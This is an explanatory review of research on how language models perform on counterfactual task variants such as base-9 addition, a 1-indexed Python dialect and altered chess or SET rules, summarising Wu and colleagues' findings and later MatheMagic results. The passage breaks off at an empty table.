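# Language Model Competence on Counterfactual and Unfamiliar Task Variants

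## What a counterfactual task is and what it is meant to test

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one of its rules changed. Large language models often add numbers, write programs and judge arguments well, but it is hard to tell from a correct answer how a model arrived at it. A model that adds correctly may have learned a general method for addition, or it may have seen so many sums in training that it can reproduce familiar answers without one. Researchers change a rule and check whether the model can still do the task, which helps distinguish these two possibilities.

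In base 10, the everyday system, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 89 is not a possible number there, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. The units column, 7 + 2, reaches nine, so it becomes 0 and 1 is carried. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also reaches nine, so it becomes 0 and 1 is carried again, which gives 100. (In base 10, this sum is 25 + 56 = 81.) The carrying procedure is the same in both systems apart from the threshold, so someone who understands it can do the base-9 sum after a sentence of explanation, while someone who only remembers that 27 and 62 make 89 will still answer 89.

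### The formal picture

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) formalized this idea in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by treating a task as a function f_w that maps an input x to an output y under a set of conditions w, called a world. In the example, f is addition, x is the pair of numerals and w includes the base, so f_w(27, 62) is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9.

The default world is the set of conditions that most written instances of a task assume. A *default task* is the task under those conditions, and a *counterfactual variant* is the same task under other stated conditions, so that the same procedure applies but the answers differ. The variant only has to be less common than the default. Base 9, for example, is not new, and Wu and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the models had never seen it.

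A conventional test holds w fixed and draws new inputs x. This can be unreliable for models trained on scraped web pages, because the training text may contain the test questions. Changing w tests a different kind of generalisation, from one version of a task to another.

The model receives a prompt, meaning the text it has to respond to, with one part that describes the question and one that describes the world. Its answer is, in the notation of Wu and colleagues,

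h(f, w, x) = arg max over y′ of P(y′ | prompt for f and x, prompt for w),

which is the output the model rates as most probable given both parts (in practice the software finds it only approximately). One of their prompts tells the model that all numbers are in base 11, lists the eleven digits from 0 to 9 and then A, and asks for 59 + 37. The right answer is 95. A model that ignores the new base will answer 96. That is a *reversion error*: an answer that would be right under the default rule and is wrong under the changed one.

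The test measures the *default-counterfactual gap*, which is accuracy on the default task minus accuracy on the variant. If a model applies a general procedure and the two versions are equally hard, the gap should be close to zero. If it has memorised answers, or procedures that only work in base 10, it should do well on the default task and badly on the variant.

A second prediction is that a model calculating its sums should become less accurate as the numbers get longer, because each added digit is another chance to make a mistake. Length should matter much less if the model has memorised the answers. So if its accuracy on longer numbers holds up in base 10 but falls in other bases, it is probably relying on memory for at least some of its base-10 answers.

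Models can both reason and recite, and Wu and colleagues describe the two as points on a continuum. Their results fit this description, since GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did substantially worse on the counterfactual variants but mostly better than chance.

Wu and colleagues accept that the gap between default and counterfactual performance parallels the ordinary difference between training and test performance in machine learning, since the default version is the most common in training. They argue that the gap is still informative because a learner that had formed the abstract concept of addition could use it in any base. The default version's frequency therefore explains a gap only for a learner that has not fully made that abstraction, and they wanted to find out whether a model has made it.

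### Checking that the model has understood the rule

A model that answers 89 to the base-9 question may be unable to add in base 9, or it may have missed the instruction and added in base 10. Only the first failure concerns the skill being tested.

Wu and colleagues handle this with a *comprehension check*, an easier question under the same description of the changed world. They write it as g_w and choose it so that its answer also differs between the two worlds. For number bases, the question is which number comes next. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10. For each base, they used the 100 smallest numbers that end in the base's highest digit, where the model must carry, and 100 that end in 0, where it must not. The second group is meant to detect a model that has noticed something odd about carrying and now carries every time.

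If a model passes the check but fails the task, it could interpret the rule but not apply it throughout the longer computation. If it fails both, the cause is unclear.

The check is meant to be easier than the task, but nobody has a measure of "easier" here, and Wu and colleagues say they relied on intuition. Sometimes the check also shares too much with the task. One of their variants is a made-up programming language that matches Python except that list positions are numbered from 1 instead of 0. Its check has the model evaluate short expressions, such as one that picks out the fourth character of a string. This already requires some program execution, so a weak score may understate how well the model grasped the rule.

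The choice of questions also matters, because a changed rule does not change every answer. Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answer in the new base differs from the base-10 answer. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025), a generator of arithmetic tests with nine rewritten rules, also includes questions whose answer stays the same, such as 2 + 2 when "+" and "×" swap meanings. The share of such questions ranges from zero under a rule that negates every result to 65% under a rule that rotates the digits of each number. O'Brien and colleagues argue that removing them would shift the mix of rules and bias models towards assuming that the ordinary answer is never right. Keeping them seems a reasonable trade-off, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. Ordinary arithmetic alone gets about 20% on this test, so a score of 20% may reflect no grasp of the new rules.

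### When the variant is simply harder

A lower score on the variant than on the original task suggests memorisation only if the two are about equally difficult. If the variant is harder, the model may score lower for that reason alone. This *difficulty confound* is the main reason for caution about these experiments.

Wu and colleagues considered difficulty when choosing their number bases, but they concede that they can't always match the difficulty of base 10 exactly. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10. Base 9 has one fewer, but its sums are longer on average. A program that followed the general procedure for carrying but occasionally made a mistake in a column would do slightly worse on sums with more columns, even if it used no memorised answers.

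The problem is clearer in a music task, where Wu and colleagues asked models for notes of a melody in an unusual key, such as the fifth note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star." A model that represents the tune as a pattern of steps in a scale should find every key about equally easy. But musicians often recall a tune in its familiar key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. A model that does the same has more room for error. Wu and colleagues answer that relying on the familiar key is itself a sign of overfitting to it. That is partly fair, but it weakens the charge of overfitting, because such a model does have a method that works in other keys, even if it is longer and less reliable.

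Other flaws make the gap too small. The supposedly unusual condition may be well represented in the training text, or the model may find a shortcut back to the familiar version. In a logic task, Wu and colleagues changed premises so that they no longer matched common sense; their illustration replaces "dogs" with "headphones". A model could put the dogs back and solve the familiar problem without reasoning about headphones. So the size of a gap alone gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on how much a model relies on memory.

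### The other meaning of "counterfactual"

In research on causation, a counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Answering such questions is a separate ability from the one counterfactual tasks are meant to test, and the shared word causes confusion.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about an office lunch. Catering trays cost $68 each before a 14% discount, and each tray also carries a service fee of unknown size. Six trays came to $353.88, and the task is to work out what eleven would have cost.

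The solver first has to work backwards to find the fee. Six trays after the discount cost $350.88, so the fees came to $3, or $0.50 a tray. Then the solver changes the number of trays to eleven and computes the new total, $648.78. These three steps are called abduction (inferring the hidden facts from what happened), intervention (making the change) and prediction (working out the result).

Base-9 addition does not require the first step of causal counterfactual reasoning, which is to infer something hidden from a past event. The solver sets the base to 9 and calculates. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore classify the arithmetic task of Wu and colleagues as an intervention, one level below counterfactuals in the standard hierarchy of causal questions. They report that the scores of strong 2025 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, drop by 25 to 40% when questions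 withhold the hidden quantity instead of revealing it. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) also uses "counterfactual" in the causal sense. Its models had to infer the random noise in an observed case and carry it over to an altered one.

A result about one kind of "counterfactual" should therefore not be quoted as evidence about the other. This limit is not a flaw in the base-9 test, which was not meant to measure causal reasoning.

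### How models acquire skills, and how they use them

Models are probably better in base 10 because of how developers train them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. The model gets far more practice with whatever the text assumes, such as base 10, than with the alternatives. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. For mathematics and code, the reward can depend on an automatic check of the answer.

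After training, a model can still pick up a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this *in-context learning* in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds more, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it has seen in training. Counterfactual variants are relevant to that question because the model is less likely to have seen them.

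An experimenter can also make the test harder by showing the model only sums worked under the changed rule, instead of stating the rule, so that the model has to infer it. O'Brien and colleagues ran both versions on the same problems. The two versions measure different things, because a model that fails when it sees only examples may never have found the rule, and its score is then weak evidence about whether it could have followed the rule.

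How much a model writes before answering also matters. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. In 2023, Wu and colleagues elicited one by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. For a base-9 sum, this lets the model work out each column separately instead of producing the whole answer at once. Developers train *reasoning models* further, by reinforcement learning, to work through problems in a long chain of thought, which takes more computation for each answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these models have made significant progress in mathematics, logic puzzles and similar areas where the steps can be verified. Most counterfactual tasks also have verifiable steps, so a gap measured on a 2023 model may not hold for its successors.

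### A changed rule and a changed objective

These experiments may also bear on the *orthogonality thesis*, an older claim about intelligence and goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and claims that more or less any level of it could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The thesis does not imply that any given combination would be easy to build.

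Even if a model's skill depends on familiar conditions, it may not depend on familiar goals, because the rule that determines how a task works is different from the objective that determines what counts as success.

Changing a task's rules is different from changing its objective, as chess shows. Wu and colleagues changed the rules when they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether a given opening was legal. Changing the objective would mean keeping the board and the moves the same but having the player try, for instance, to lose its queen as early as possible. In symbols, suppose that an action a in situation x leads to an outcome T_w(x, a), and that u scores the outcomes. A good player picks the action with the highest u(T_w(x, a)). Changing the rules replaces w, and changing the objective replaces u. Wu and colleagues' formalism has no separate term for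 u, because success always means giving the answer f_w(x).

It can be hard to tell a changed rule from a changed objective. In the card game SET, three cards form a set if, on each attribute, they are all alike or all different. Wu and colleagues changed this for the number of symbols, so that two cards must match and the third must differ. This could be called a new rule of the game or a new objective for the player. Most of the experiments, however, clearly change the rules and keep the objective. A model adding in base 9 is still trying to find the correct sum, so even complete failure would not show how well it could pursue an unusual objective under ordinary rules.

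## Eleven familiar tasks with one rule changed

Base-9 addition was one of eleven tasks in the study by Wu and colleagues, which began as a 2023 preprint and appeared in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The other tasks include chess openings and guitar chords. GPT-4 did worse on every task when a rule changed, often losing more than half its accuracy. The results for the weaker models are harder to interpret.

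Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM-2. They used the second-largest version of PaLM-2 because the largest was not publicly available. Much stronger models have since replaced these 2023 models, so the scores below don't describe current systems.

### The tasks

The count of eleven treats running code and writing code as separate tasks.

| Task | Default rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
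|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next number after a given one |
| Predicting what a program prints | Python, where list positions start from 0 | A made-up language where they start from 1 | Evaluate short expressions |
| Writing a program | As above | As above | As above |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | English order: subject, verb, object | The five other possible orders | Put a three-word sentence back into English order |
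| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises that fit common sense | Premises rewritten to violate it | Choose between the original premise and the rewritten one |
| Placing objects in a room | North is (0, −1), east is (1, 0) | Directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | Restate the coordinates of the four directions |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright | Upside down, or turned by 90 or 180 degrees | Draw a line at the top of the picture and transform it too |
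| Fingering chords on guitar and ukulele | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | Name the notes at given frets |
| Recalling a note of a famous melody | C major | 20 other keys | Name a note of the key's scale |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Standard starting position | Knights and bishops swap places | Name their starting squares |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | The number of symbols is the same on all three cards or different on all three | Two cards match and one differs | Judge whether three given cards form a set |

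Each model answered every question twice, once without a chain of thought and once with one, except when writing programs, which it did only without one. The main tests included no worked examples.

For most tasks, the researchers kept only questions on which the changed rule changes the answer. In the program-reading task, they used 113 test cases whose output differs between Python and ThonPy, their made-up language. An example in Wu and colleagues' slides for the paper sorts the strings "ab" and "ba" by the character at position 1. In Python that is the second character, so "ba" comes first. In ThonPy it is the first character, so "ab" comes first. A model can't just subtract one from every position, because negative positions and dictionaries (tables that store values under keys) work the same way in both languages.

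The tests included 1,000 sums in each base and 400 chess openings, but only 81 logic problems and 56 melody questions in C major. A difference of a few points therefore means little in the smaller tests.

### Addition

Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first without and then with a chain of thought.

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3 / 60.2 | 23.4 / 38.6 | 100.0 / 98.2 | 38.4 / 56.5 | 63.0 / 74.0 |
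| GPT-3.5 | 8.3 / 12.6 | 6.6 / 9.8 | 100.0 / 99.0 | 3.8 / 2.7 | 17.7 / 17.7 |
| Claude 1.3 | 22.3 / 1.4 | 0.2 / 0.9 | 99.8 / 98.7 | 6.6 / 4.0 | 32.4 / 6.6 |
| PaLM-2 | 6.4 / 1.1 | 2.2 / 0.6 | 98.7 / 82.2 | 3.4 / 0.5 | 23.4 / 1.2 |

Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 got every base-10 sum right but fewer than a quarter of the base-9 sums. When asked for the next number in base 9, it was correct 90% of the time. So it could apply the base-9 rule, at least in simple cases, but not reliably through a whole addition.

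The other models' scores are lower but less informative. On the base-9 comprehension check, Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 53.5%. Half of the check's questions have the same answer in base 9 and base 10, because they are about the successor of a number ending in 0. A model that ignored the new base would therefore score about 50% on the check. It would also get every sum wrong, because the test includes only sums whose answers differ between the two bases.

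Wu and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy from near-perfect to near-zero strongly suggests that a model uses methods tied to the default rule, even if it did poorly on the check. But a model that had missed the instruction would show the same drop. The argument is convincing for GPT-4 and much less so for Claude and PaLM-2.

### Code, chess and SET

The next table gives accuracy as a percentage. PaLM-2 is missing from the program-reading task because its output limit cut off most of its answers.

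| Task | Model | Default | Changed rule | Default, chain of thought | Changed rule, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading programs | GPT-4 | 58.4 | 18.6 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 39.8 | 9.7 | 54.0 | 10.6 |
| | Claude 1.3 | 35.4 | 13.3 | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Chess openings | GPT-4 | 73.8 | 50.0 | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 60.1 | 54.4 | 60.2 | 48.9 |
| | Claude 1.3 | 59.2 | 50.0 | 60.2 | 50.4 |
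| | PaLM-2 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 51.2 |
| SET | GPT-4 | 100.0 | 21.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 73.0 | 4.0 | 37.0 | 7.0 |
| | Claude 1.3 | 55.0 | 21.0 | 64.0 | 35.0 |
| | PaLM-2 | 55.0 | 17.0 | 62.0 | 13.0 |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4 passed 90.9% of the comprehension questions about ThonPy but correctly predicted only 24.8% of the outputs. It did better at writing programs. On the 53 problems where the standard solution breaks under the new numbering, its success rate on a single attempt fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. On the full collection of 164 problems, it fell from 87.4% to 68.2%. The drop may have been smaller than for predicting outputs because someone writing a program can sometimes avoid numbered positions, for example by looping over the items of a list, while someone reading a program has to follow the code as it is.

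In chess, half of the openings were legal only from the standard position and half only from the altered one, so guessing would score 50%. Although GPT-4 named the new starting squares of the knights and bishops without a mistake, its best score on the altered game was 53.6%, which is not clearly better than guessing in a sample of 400.

Apart from arithmetic without a chain of thought, SET produced GPT-4's largest drop, from 100% to 21%. The changed rule probably makes the puzzle itself harder. The model sees a board of twelve cards and two of the three cards in a set, and has to find the third. The two cards determine the third completely under the ordinary rules, but the changed rule always allows two values for its number of symbols. For example, if the known cards show one and two symbols, the third may show either. The model therefore has to look for two candidate cards instead of one.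 This difficulty confound likely accounts for some of the 79-point drop, though the extra step seems too small to account for all of it.

### Language, space and music

GPT-4 found the main subject and verb in 88% of English sentences and in 63 to 68% of sentences in the other five word orders. Claude did slightly better on all five unusual orders than on English, with or without a chain of thought. But it scored only 55% on English, and we can learn little from the gap when the model barely has the skill in the default case.

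The logic problems asked whether a conclusion follows from several premises. GPT-4's accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 98.8% on the original problems to 82.7% on versions whose premises contradicted common sense. Wu and colleagues had chosen problems for which GPT-4 rated all the original premises true and its rating of the conclusion matched the right answer. A model could therefore solve the originals by common sense. That didn't help with the changed versions, so the 82.7% is probably the better guide to how well GPT-4 could reason from premises alone.

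In the room task, GPT-4 gave coordinates for three objects and scored a point only if all three were correct. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 98% on the default map and 71% with north and south swapped. On the other altered maps, it scored between 9% and 24%. It got a perfect score on the comprehension check, but the question included the new coordinates, so the model only had to copy them.

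For the drawings, people judged whether each picture showed the right object in the right orientation. GPT-4's success rate with a chain of thought fell from 86% to about 50% when it had to rotate the object or draw it upside down. It often drew the object upright anyway. That can't explain the whole drop, because its score also fell for objects with no natural upright position, from 76.2% to between 58.0% and 69.8%, depending on the transformation.

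GPT-4's weakest default performance was in music. It found a correct fingering for 47.5% of guitar chords and 39.8% of ukulele chords in standard tuning. On retuned ukuleles, it found one for less than 3% of chords without a chain of thought. Even with a chain of thought, its accuracy at recalling notes of melodies fell from 64.3% in C major to 44.9% in other keys. Those keys include some that musicians almost never use, such as B-sharp major, whose scale needs double sharps. The awkward notation may have lowered its score.

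### Common rules and nearby rules

A changed rule can be close to the default and still be rare. Bases 9 and 11 are the nearest neighbours of base 10, but programmers often use base 8 and especially base 16, so these probably appear more in training text. GPT-4 did better in both than in either neighbour, and the other models mostly did too. (Claude with a chain of thought is an exception, with 1.4% in base 8 and 4.0% in base 11.)

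This result also helps separate difficulty from familiarity. If base 9 is harder than base 10 because its sums have more digits on average, base 8 should be harder still. But without a chain of thought, GPT-4 got 82.3% of base-8 sums right and only 23.4% of base-9 sums. Greater familiarity with base 8 can explain this difference, whereas digit count can't. Wu and colleagues did not count how often each base occurs in the training data, which the companies had not released, so familiarity remains an inference.

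Similar signs appeared in other tasks. In the room task, swapping north and south usually lowered performance the least, perhaps because the vertical axis points up in some plotting libraries and down in others. In the guitar task, GPT-4 did better with drop D, a popular tuning that lowers the lowest string from E to D, than with any other altered tuning.

Accuracy also seems to fall with distance from the default tuning, though less consistently. Excluding drop D, GPT-4's chain-of-thought accuracy on the guitar task was 24.2% and 12.5% for two tunings that move one string by one note, 14.2% when one string moved by two notes, and 10.0% when two strings changed. One of the one-note changes lowered accuracy more than the two-note change did.

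### Longer sums

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on longer sums, using chain-of-thought prompting, to look for signs of memorisation. Between two-digit and four-digit sums, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9, and from 56.5% to 8.9% in base 11. They interpret the slower decline in base 10 as an effect of memorisation.

But accuracy also declines slowly when a model calculates its answers. If a model gets each column right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will get 0.99², or about 98%, of two-digit sums right and 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of four-digit sums. A gradual decline alone therefore doesn't show that the model is recalling answers.

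There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 can hardly have memorised most of their sums. It more likely had a procedure that worked well in base 10 and transferred badly to other bases. In their slides, Wu and colleagues distinguish memorising particular answers from overfitting to one version of a task. The arithmetic results support overfitting better than memorisation.

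### Chains of thought and worked examples

A chain of thought usually helped, but it lowered GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 by 22 points and PaLM-2's accuracy in base 10 by 16 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to think step by step may lead a model to treat an easy problem as a hard one. Alternatively, the model may have memorised the answers without being able to derive them, and so make mistakes when it has to write out the derivation.

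Worked examples helped GPT-4 more. In a separate experiment, the prompt contained up to 16 sums in the relevant base, each solved column by column, followed by a new two-digit sum for GPT-4 to solve.

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
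| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

With 16 examples, the gap disappeared in base 8 and shrank to between 11 and 13 points in the other bases. A single example made things worse in bases 11 and 16, the two that need letters as digits, and Wu and colleagues suspect the letters were the cause.

They conclude that more examples alone are unlikely to close the gap, because the gains were levelling off. That seems right for base 9, where going from 8 to 16 examples added less than 3 points. The conclusion is less clear for base 11, where the same step added 7 points.

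One example can't teach a model much arithmetic, so for its base 8 score to jump, GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed to add in that base. This affects how to read the main results, because at least in this case, the score without examples understated what the model could do.

### Whether true premises help

The logic problems come from FOLIO, a collection of 1,204 reasoning problems in ordinary English. Most of its premises are true, but some are false and others can't be checked, such as a statement about what an unknown person named John can cook. Wu and colleagues used this variation to test whether a model reasons better from true premises, so they didn't need to rewrite any problems.

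They asked each model whether it thought every premise and conclusion was true, false or uncertain. Then they fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. If p is the probability that the language model solves a problem, the regression has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅x₅.

The x terms describe the problem. One is the number of premises, and three are the shares of premises that the model considers true, false and uncertain. The last is whether the model's belief about the conclusion happens to match the correct answer. A positive coefficient b means that the model does better as that feature increases. If a model reasons only from the given premises, their real-world truth should not affect its performance, so the coefficients for truth should be zero.

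All four models did better with more true premises and worse with more false or uncertain ones, and most of these effects were statistically significant. The models also did better when their assessment of the conclusion matched the correct answer, as would happen if a model sometimes judged a conclusion by its plausibility and ignored the premises.

The regression can't prove that the truth of the premises caused the difference, because problems with odd premises may be harder in other ways. The rewritten problems help because they change whether the premises are true but keep the logical structure, and GPT-4 lost accuracy on those too.

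### Reasoning and reciting on a continuum

In most of these experiments, whatever made the default task harder also made the variant harder. GPT-4 with a chain of thought found the last card of a SET every time under the ordinary rules, but its score fell to 24% when it had to find two cards and 15% when it had to find all three. Under the changed rule, the corresponding scores were 61%, 6% and 3%. Chords that were hard in standard tuning tended to be hard in altered tunings, and models that did well on a default task mostly did well on its variant.

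Wu and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that some of the models' skill transfers, and so conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They also defend ordinary benchmarks, because a model's default score still helps predict its score on a variant, even if the default score is usually higher.

The room task is an exception to the pattern. GPT-4 had the best default score but lost the most when the map changed. PaLM-2, using a chain of thought, scored 84% on the default map, 95% with north and south swapped, and 91% with the map rotated by 180 degrees. The two models may have been trained on different data, and the changed maps may have been familiar to PaLM-2. Wu and colleagues also mention research on "inverse scaling", in which larger models do worse than smaller ones on tasks that contradict their training text because they rely more on that text.

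### How far to trust the gap

Besides the difficulty confound, the gap can look too large because a model misunderstood the changed rule. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the comprehension checks only partly exclude this possibility, and the three weaker models often did poorly on those checks.

The gap can also look too small if models encountered a variant in training or can convert it back to the familiar version. For example, people have probably posted code for rotated drawings online. The prompt for the drawing task banned commands that rotate or scale a finished picture, but Wu and colleagues found no similar way to prevent conversion in the logic task. They think this may be why scores on the altered logic problems were generally high.

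A more basic objection is that the finding is trivial, because any learner does best on what it has practised most. Wu and colleagues answer with their argument about the abstract concept of addition and with the example of physicists, who use mathematics to make predictions about universes very unlike our own. The direction of the gap was predictable, as the objection implies, but its size was not. A user who relied on GPT-4's perfect score in base 10 would have greatly overestimated its accuracy in base 9.

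Wu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that a better prompt would remove the gap, but they consider it unlikely because the gap appeared across tasks with very different prompts. Their own base-8 result shows that a better prompt can remove the gap in a particular case. They also expect that people would manage most of the variants if they had enough time. They did not test this, but later studies of people and models address it more directly.

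"Reasoning or Reciting?" warns against taking a high score on a familiar task as proof of a general skill. It doesn't treat specialised methods as a fault in themselves, since a model that could only add in base 10 would still be useful.

### Later uses of the tasks

No published rerun of the whole suite on models from 2025 or 2026 is known. Two later papers reuse the addition task, but neither measures the same gap.

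*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes the number-base questions in a collection of eleven datasets. Yang and colleagues recast each question as a causal problem and gave the model a diagram of what depends on what. For the final answer, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 82.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 65.4. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's because the format and scoring differ. The paper also reports no base-10 score, so the gap between base 10 and the other bases can't be calculated.

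In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) gave questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7 to small open models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. By default, the models mostly worked straight through to an answer. When the researchers made the response begin with a word such as "Okay", the models more often stopped to check and correct their steps, and performance rose by up to 60%. This resembles the effect of a single worked example on GPT-4 in base 8. In both cases, the failure came partly from how the model approached the question rather than from an inability to add.

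Tests with other material suggest that such gaps persisted in at least some newer models. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compared answers about databases before and after their contents were changed. It found that the score of GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model, did not drop on direct lookups but fell 18.92 points on the questions that needed the longest reasoning.

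## Arithmetic with rewritten rules in newer models

Wu and colleagues tested how well models follow a new rule. O'Brien and colleagues use their MatheMagic test to also measure how well models find one. They first posted the test in October 2025 and have since revised it. The models they tested include Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 series from 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, and several 2026 studies test some of the successors on changed rules.

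### Nine ways to change a sum

The questions start as calculations from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, so the models have probably seen many of them with their ordinary answers. Most of the calculations have a single operation. A program picks a calculation, applies one of nine rules and computes the new answer. A random seed sets the details, such as the new base, so researchers can generate a new test if one leaks into training data. The main results are averages over five tests of 405 questions each.

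| Changed rule | Answer to 123 + 10 |
|---|---|
| Operators take on other operators' meanings (here "+" means "×") | 1230 |
| Two digits trade places (here 1 and 2) | 133 |
| Every number has its digits reversed | 223 |
| Every number has its digits rotated (here by one position) | 331 |
| A constant is added to the result (here 5) | 138 |
| The result changes sign | −133 |
| Only the remainder after a division counts (here by 11) | 1 |
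| A trigonometric value replaces the first number (here cos 60°) | 10.5 |
| The result is written in another base (here base 8) | 205 |

When "+" means multiplication, the solver only has to compute 123 × 10. Reversing the place values takes more steps. The solver reverses 123 to 321 and 10 to 01, or 1, adds them to get 322, and then reverses that to get 223.

Swapping the digits 1 and 2 leaves the answer at 133. Because of such coincidences, using only ordinary arithmetic yields a score of about 20% on this test.

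### Following a rule and finding one

In the rule-stated setting, the prompt includes a short hint, such as "The digits 1 and 7 were exchanged." In the other setting, the prompt contains only solved examples, up to 512, and the model has to work out the rule. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the nine rules.

| Model | Rule stated, no examples | 8 examples, no rule | 64 examples, no rule | 512 examples, no rule |
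|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.3 |

Qwen2.5 72B was only two points behind GPT-5 when the rule was stated, but 36 points behind with 512 examples and no rule. GPT-5, the reasoning model, was therefore ahead here mainly because it was better at finding rules.

The lowest scores in the examples-only setting partly reflect ambiguity. If the only example is 2 + 3 = 6, "+" may mean "×", or the rule may be to add 1 to every result. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by having another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, turn the explanation for each wrong answer into a small program. They gave the answer credit if the program reproduced both it and all the examples. This raised GPT-5's score by up to 59 points with one example but made almost no difference from 16 examples onwards, when a wrong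 answer usually meant that the model had not found a rule that fitted the examples.

The same check showed that on the questions GPT-5 missed with 512 examples, its stated rule was always wrong, though it applied that rule correctly 99.2% of the time.

Qwen2.5 72B was much better at carrying out some rules than at discovering them. Given 512 examples, it scored 30.7% on the trigonometric rule without a hint and 99.6% with one. For reversed place values, the scores were 24.9% and 85.3%. On base changes, a hint raised its score only from 36.0% to 43.6%. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that base conversion is hard to carry out as well as to discover, in line with the 2023 results.

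The wording of the prompt may also have contributed to the low base-change scores. A hint such as "The numeral system changed to base 8" doesn't make clear that the numbers in the question stay in base 10. The prompt also includes a fixed instruction to "answer using decimal numbers only", which was probably meant to prevent fractions, but a model could take it as a request for base 10. The 512 examples should have cleared this up, but a model without examples had only the hint and the instruction. That may be one reason GPT-5 did slightly better from examples than from the stated rule.

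### What reversion errors measure

O'Brien and colleagues sort wrong answers into three kinds. For 123 + 10 with reversed place values, the ordinary sum, 133, is a reversion error. If a model skips the final reversal and answers 322, that is a *novel error*, because it is wrong under both the old and new rules. A *format error* is an answer that the scoring program can't read.

A high rate of reversion errors, in which a model gives the ordinary rule's answer, is better evidence of that rule's influence than a low score is. A low score could just mean that the variant is harder, but in that case the model should make varied errors, and few would exactly match the ordinary answer.

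But a reversion error is informative only if the model had enough information to do better. When a model has no rule and no examples, ordinary arithmetic is a sensible guess, and most models gave few other answers. The smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, made format errors 61.5% of the time. After O'Brien and colleagues removed questions with coincidentally correct answers, no model scored above 0.4% in this condition.

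As the number of examples grew, Qwen2.5 72B made fewer reversion errors under most rules and more novel errors. It increasingly applied a new rule, though not always correctly. Reversion errors remained common even with 512 examples when the rule swapped two digits or reversed the place values.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models treated the examples as mistakes and ignored them, using prompts in which every example followed a different rule. With 64 of these inconsistent examples, Qwen2.5 14B gave the ordinary answer 44.5% of the time on questions where it was wrong, compared with 14.5% when the examples were consistent. So the model did respond to a consistent pattern, even when it couldn't work out the rule behind it.

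When the task was to rotate the digits, Qwen2.5 72B scored about the same however many examples it was given, and worse when it was given the rule. The ordinary answer is often right on this task, because rotating a two-digit number such as 52 by two positions gives 52 again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that stating a new rule makes a model more likely to change the answer.

### Replacing the operators with letters

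A changed rule is both unfamiliar and in conflict with something the model has learned. To separate the two, O'Brien and colleagues compared the swapped operators with a version that replaces the operators with capital letters, so that 5 + 4 becomes 5 A 4. In both versions, the model must infer from examples what each symbol does, but only the swapped operators have a familiar meaning that it must set aside.

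| Model and symbols | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
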